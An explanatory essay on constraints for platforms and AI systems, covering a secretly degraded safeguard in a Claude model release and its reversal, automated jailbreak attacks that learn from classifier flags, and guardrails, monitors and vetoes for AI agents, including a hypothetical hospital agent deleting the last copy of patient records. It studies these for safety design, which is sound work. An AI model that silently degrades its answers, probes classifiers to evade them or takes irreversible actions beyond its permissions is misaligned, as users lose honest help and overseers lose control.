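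The Act has also given researchers better data. *Beyond Removal* (2025) sorts visibility reduction into four types and uses a public database of platforms' statements of reasons to study how they use it.

News organisations have had a stronger right since August 2025, when the European Media Freedom Act came into force for large platforms. A platform must give a media company its reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting the visibility of the company's content under the platform's own terms, according to a written answer from the European Commission to the European Parliament.

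### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A developer can also make a language model's answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It notified users when its biology and cybersecurity filters switched them to a weaker model, but not when another safeguard worsened answers to some AI development requests. The launch announcement didn't mention that safeguard.

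*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's safety tests, and sets out the arguments on both sides. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building systems for large-scale training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

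Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, steering vectors change its activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of new or existing parameters. The passage doesn't specify when Anthropic used each method or how much worse the answers became. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase apparent distress. Anthropic intended the safeguard to make the model perform worse, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found lower test scores as an unwanted side effect of steering a model.

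Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's separate explanation for keeping the restriction secret. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

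Some jailbreak research supports the first part of this argument. The UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that improves its prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. A silent safeguard gives such an attack no clear signal, because the attacker would have to judge whether each answer was slightly worse than it should be. But the same argument would favour silent safeguards for cybersecurity requests, where Anthropic used visible filters.

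Silence also prevents honest users from recognising mistakes. Suppose an AI researcher normally gets a poor answer to 10% of requests, and the safeguard wrongly affects 1% of the researcher's requests and makes half of those answers poor. After any one poor answer, the probability that the safeguard was active is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.05$$

The researcher would usually be wrong to blame the safeguard but could never rule it out. Users could not report false positives, so Anthropic would have less information about them and less reason to reduce them. Anthropic could also extend the safeguard to more subjects without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers had particular reason to worry because much of their work resembles developing frontier models.

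In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, says Anthropic is entitled to use visible filters and describes the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, also treats the restriction as legitimate and the secrecy as a serious mistake.

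Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity, and API developers would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

A commenter on the silent safeguards essay soon triggered what appeared to be a safeguard while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The system switched to Opus 4.8, whose answers were good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed without the notification.

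Another commenter compared the original safeguard to shadow banning and argued that it would fool only ordinary users, since a well-funded laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weaker answers. A third replied that a laboratory would have nothing to compare those answers with if it had never seen Fable 5's full ability. People who post on social media have the same difficulty, because they don't know how far their posts would normally have spread.

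### How people and platforms adapt

The formulas for vetoes and downweighting take the base policy as given, but people change what they post in response to these constraints. Suppose a platform applies a weight of 0.5 to every borderline post, halving its reach. If authors respond by writing twice as many, people see as much borderline content as before. If authors write half as many because such posts no longer bring them attention, exposure falls by three quarters.

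In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan describes how US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A constraint that changes which posts get attention could also change how politicians write.

Rescaling has no exact counterpart on a platform either. When Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people posted roughly seven fewer comments there, so total activity fell.

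Reinforcement learning agents, like a platform's users, adapt to constraints, and Langlois and Everitt showed that how the agents adapt depends on their learning algorithm. A designer can choose that algorithm, but a platform has no similar control over what its users learn. If it tells users why it demoted their posts, some will follow the rule and others will look for its limits. Telling them nothing makes both harder.

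The platform's system also keeps changing. Gillespie recounts that YouTube redesigned its recommendations to increase watch time, and that by 2016 recommendations accounted for 70% of watch time. The company later demoted some of the videos its system had been promoting. If a ranking system keeps learning from engagement and borderline posts attract more of it, their scores may rise until a fixed penalty makes little difference. A trained policy can offset a soft weight in a similar way.

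## When a constraint should be absolute

A learned policy can offset a fixed penalty on an action, but it can't offset a veto, which sets the action's probability to zero. However, vetoes also block harmless actions. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to allow harmful actions or to block harmless ones, and on the designer's other goals.

### The argument for a veto

Suppose a harm costs $H$, a needless block costs $B$, and an action has risk $p$. Allowing the action costs $pH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

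$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

With $H = 99$ and $B = 1$, the threshold is 1%.

The system could also allow the action with some probability $x$. The expected loss is then $x\,pH + (1-x)(1-p)B$, which is a straight line in $x$, so it is lowest when $x$ is zero or one. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is 4.95 for always allowing the action, 0.95 for always blocking it, and 1.75 for allowing it one time in five. Randomizing also increases the expected loss for safer actions. At a risk of 0.2%, always allowing the action has an expected loss of 0.20, and blocking it one time in five raises that to 0.36.

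The argument needs four premises:

- Harms and needless blocks have costs on a common scale.
- The risk estimate is calibrated, so that actions with an estimated risk of 1% cause harm 1% of the time.
- Only the expected cost matters.
- The decision stands alone and doesn't affect what the system can learn or do later.

A calibrated estimate can carry little information. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical result by Neyman and Pearson to checks on AI agents that send email or move money. Among rules that use the same information and have the same rate of missed violations, the one with the fewest needless blocks ranks actions by how much more likely the evidence would be if the action were a violation than if it weren't. It blocks actions above a cutoff and decides at random only for those exactly at the cutoff.

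For example, suppose a classifier gives a high score to 60% of violations and 1% of acceptable actions, a medium score to 30% and 9%, and a low score to the rest. To miss at most 25% of violations, the system should block every action with a high score and half of those with a medium score. It then blocks 5.5% of acceptable actions.

### A limit on average risk

The miss rate in that example is an average, and a limit on an average can require a policy to randomise. The standard result, from Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, covers problems with finitely many states and actions and $K$ limits on expected discounted costs. If any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and uses at most $K$ more actions in total than a policy with one fixed action per state. With a single limit, that policy randomises in at most one state, between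 two actions.

*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies this result to trials that adjust patients' chances of each treatment as data arrive. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for countably many states, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar bound for long-run averages.

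Suppose a car meets three situations equally often. In each, it can choose a safe option or a risky one with a 3% chance of harm. The risky option gains 9 points in the first situation, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. The average risk must not exceed 1.5%. The table shows how often the car takes the risky option under three rules.

| Rule | Gain of 9 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 1 | Average gain | Average risk |
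|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without randomising | Always | Never | Never | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| Best overall | Always | Half the time | Never | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| Same weight everywhere | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time | 2.3 | 1.5% |

Soft downweighting from a uniform base policy treats the three situations alike, because their risky options are equally risky. The best policy randomises in only one of them, and in each of the others it either always takes the risky option or never does. Altman's result therefore justifies occasional randomisation, but not a weight that falls smoothly with risk.

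The coin toss can also happen in advance. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) proves that with $m$ limits, some optimal policy combines at most $m + 1$ deterministic policies. In the example, half the cars could be set to always take the second risky option and the other half to never take it. The average risk would be the same, but some passengers would face twice the risk of others.

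### Other reasons to leave some probability

Smooth weights follow from a different aim, staying close to the base policy. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 2 times the KL divergence to the expected cost, and the base policy allows an action with a 5% risk 90% of the time. Allowing the action costs 4 more than blocking it, so the best policy multiplies the odds of allowing it by $e^{-4/2}$, and the probability falls to 55%. Staying close makes sense if the base policy has qualities that the costs leave out, such as fluent writing. But even a graded rule becomes a veto in practice when the cost of harm is high enough. If the harm costs 999,999 instead of 99, the factor is about $e^{-25{,}000}$.

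The need to learn can also justify taking a risk. Suppose an unfamiliar action is either always harmful, with a probability of 5%, or never harmful. Trying it once would show which, at an expected loss of 4.95, whereas blocking it carries an expected loss of 0.95 each time. The trial is worthwhile if the choice will come up at least six times. This favours one deliberate trial followed by a firm decision, rather than taking the action at a permanently reduced rate.

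Poor risk estimates are a weaker objection to a sharp cutoff than they may seem, because the extra loss from a wrong decision is $B + H$ times the distance between the true risk and the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, wrongly allowing an action with a risk of 1.1% loses only 0.1, while allowing one with a risk of 5% loses 4. Noise close to the threshold may make behaviour erratic, but it causes little loss.

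Randomising helps more when the designer knows only a range for the risk and wants to limit the worst mistake. If the risk is between 0 and 3%, always allowing the action could do worse than the best decision by 2, and always blocking it by 1. Allowing it a third of the time limits this shortfall to 0.67. If the loss from harm is 999,999, however, then by the same calculation the action should be allowed only about once in 30,000 times.

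### A catastrophe, a rude answer and an unknown risk

An AI agent that manages a hospital's computers might try to delete an archive that has a 1% chance of being the only copy of the patients' records. If losing the records is a million times as bad as a needless delay, blocking the deletion is better whenever that chance is above about one in a million. With a needless delay counted as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is about 1 unit for blocking the deletion and 10,000 for allowing it. Allowing it only one time in a hundred still gives an expected harm of about 101 units.

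Irreversibility strengthens the case for a veto because nobody can repair the damage and the system can't learn from the mistake. But a threshold of one in a million requires an estimate that is accurate at that level. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is that low would take about three million trials without harm. Without such evidence, an estimate just below the threshold gives little assurance.

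A rule that a program can check exactly avoids this difficulty. The hospital's system could count the copies of a file and refuse to delete the last one. Ray similarly contrasts a daily cap on transfers, which software can enforce exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which depends on a fallible judge. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. Otherwise, a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not determine how often a guard will make mistakes in practice.

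The threshold must also apply to the risk itself, not to how an action compares with the others. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the best action has a 75% chance of avoiding harm. A shield that requires at least 0.6 times the best action's chance allows actions with only a 45% chance. An absolute threshold of 0.6 rules those out but needs a fallback for states in which no action passes.

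The argument fails if blocking is dangerous too. For a system that controls an emergency shutdown, a needless block could be as bad as a needless shutdown. Then $B$ is close to $H$, and the threshold rises towards 50%.

If a mildly rude answer is about as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is instead 50%. For an answer with a 30% chance of being rude, the expected loss is 0.30 if it is allowed, 0.70 if it is blocked, and 0.42 if it is blocked 30% of the time. A threshold still gives a slightly lower expected loss, but the difference is so small that a wish to preserve the model's style could easily outweigh it.

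The system can also learn from rude answers. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust a graded penalty after each result. Several overseers score every candidate action and a safe baseline, such as declining to answer. The penalty $\Delta$ is the total difference between an action's scores and the baseline's. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda \Delta$, then updates

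$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - d)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, $d$ is the target average and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If a rude answer counts as a loss of 1 and the target is 5%, one rude answer raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 polite ones lower it.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below the target, even if an adversary picks the situations. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched their targets. The overseers' scores don't need to be calibrated, because the feedback adjusts the penalty. If the scores are poor, though, the system may have to fall back on the baseline often and become less useful. The guarantee also requires that the baseline be safe and that the system observe the losses, but the hospital would observe its first loss only after the harm was done.

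When an action's risk is unknown, a veto prevents the agent from finding out whether the action is safe, but trying it at random could be disastrous. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent on its own can't avoid this conflict. In a fully general environment, an agent that is certain to learn the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those from which it can't recover.

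Their agent leaves such exploration to trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, familiar behaviour looks safe, while an unfamiliar plan might still lead to $-L$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 1% chance of receiving $-L$ from then on makes a plan worth about −9 at best. If even the best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random to show the agent new strategies, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

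Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own policy is never the first to cause a new kind of event if a short enough program can recognise that event. The mentors don't have to recognise every danger, but if one of them does something dangerous, the agent is no longer guaranteed not to do it too. The proofs apply to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, so practical versions would need approximations.

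### A veto at high risk and correction below it

A designer can reserve the veto for the most dangerous situations and use milder measures for the rest. Chen and Nan (2026) built a guardrail that works this way for simulated robots in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*. The guardrail leaves the robot's trained policy unchanged and checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

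A separate network estimates the risk of a collision and a more gradual cost for entering dangerous positions. If the robot isn't moving towards the nearest obstacle, the guardrail accepts the action. If the robot is moving towards an obstacle, is very close to it and has a high estimated collision risk, a recovery policy takes over. In less urgent cases, the guardrail searches for a safer action near the proposed one if the collision risk is fairly high, if a moderate collision risk coincides with a high gradual cost, or if two versions of the risk estimate disagree.

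The guardrail searches for a safer action and uses it only if it lowers the estimated collision risk by a set margin. Otherwise the robot carries out its original action, even if the estimated risk is very high, unless the obstacle is close enough for a takeover. The correction changes the action itself, so it is closer to projection than to soft downweighting.

The table shows the share of episodes with a collision in two mazes, averaged over three training runs.

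| Maze | No guardrail | Correction only | Takeover only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62% | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Large | 63% | 46% | 51% | 40% |

The combination was safest in both mazes, and the robots reached their goals about as often as before. In a task where a robot arm had to move an object past a wall, takeover alone cut the share of steps in contact with the wall from 26.8% to 3.3%. Adding correction cut it further, to 0.5%, and made takeovers less frequent. Chen and Nan trained each version for this task only once, so the difference between 3.3% and 0.5% could be due to chance.

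The same experiments included Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches to a recovery policy at a single risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm avoided most collisions but never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed 92% of tasks but hit the wall in 97% of episodes. Vetoes don't have to cause this problem. The Chalmers guardrail completed 95% of tasks with takeover alone. Its recovery policy adjusts the proposed action instead of replacing it, and takes over only under stricter conditions.

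Both cutoffs depend on the accuracy of the risk network, which keeps learning while the guardrail is active. If an approach would cause a crash 80% of the time and takeovers prevent nine out of ten of those crashes, the crash rate in the data is only 8%. Chen and Nan warn that the network may gradually underestimate such dangers, and they describe this as a problem for any safety system that intervenes when it estimates a high risk. They also note that their tests had no sensor delays or moving obstacles.

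*SAGE* (2026) combines the two kinds of constraint differently, for generative AI. The system can answer normally, give a limited safe answer, refuse and redirect the user, send the case for internal review, or start an incident process. A hard mask blocks the incident process unless someone outside the system has authorised it and a separate legal test is met. The absolute rule depends partly on an authorisation that software can verify, while estimated risk guides the choice among the remaining responses. The system judges each response by its highest expected loss across all the probabilities of misuse that fit the evidence. If the designer makes that range of probabilities too narrow, it may leave out the true one, and if the range is too wide, the system will treat many harmless requests as dangerous.

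### Blocking on a cautious estimate

A guardrail can also base its veto on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, it may ignore a correct warning from a minority.

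To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their posterior probability, which is their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Fraction of the total so far | Predicted risk |
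|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5% |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.08 | 4% |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

The average predicted risk is about 1.5%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and uses a risk of 4%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also keeps the fourth and uses a risk of 50%. If the threshold for blocking is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action only with $\alpha = 0.01$.

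Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\varepsilon$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ the true risk stays at or below the cautious estimate at every step. If that prior is 0.25 and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125. The true theory must therefore be among those the system considers, and the designer needs a lower limit on its prior. A second bound doesn't require choosing $\alpha$, but it assumes independent data from a fixed source. It holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.

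A test of the guardrails used a simple game with ten actions, in which any reward above a limit causes an explosion and ends the game. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

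When $\alpha$ was large, the estimate was still at or above the true risk much of the time, but it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. An average measure of calibration can hide errors about the most dangerous actions. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks allowed many explosions when the threshold was as high as 10%, since taking 25 actions that each have a 10% risk gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

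In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which predicts and explains events but has no goals of its own. It would flag an action if the probability of harm passed a threshold or if any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals implied harm. The second condition protects against misreading a rule, but it would block much harmless behaviour if "reasonable" were defined very broadly.

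Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this proposal further. Their training method doesn't reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, so that the predictor has no incentive to steer events. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it.

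This rule measures relative changes, so it can conflict with the cost calculation. With a log-odds threshold of 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million (an increase of 0.69) but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60% (an increase of 0.41). The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice.

Small increases in risk can add up across answers, as they can with shields that judge one step at a time. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases add, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and acknowledge that the rule for single answers does not guarantee that this limit is met. To divide the limit among the answers, a designer would first have to establish how their effects combine.
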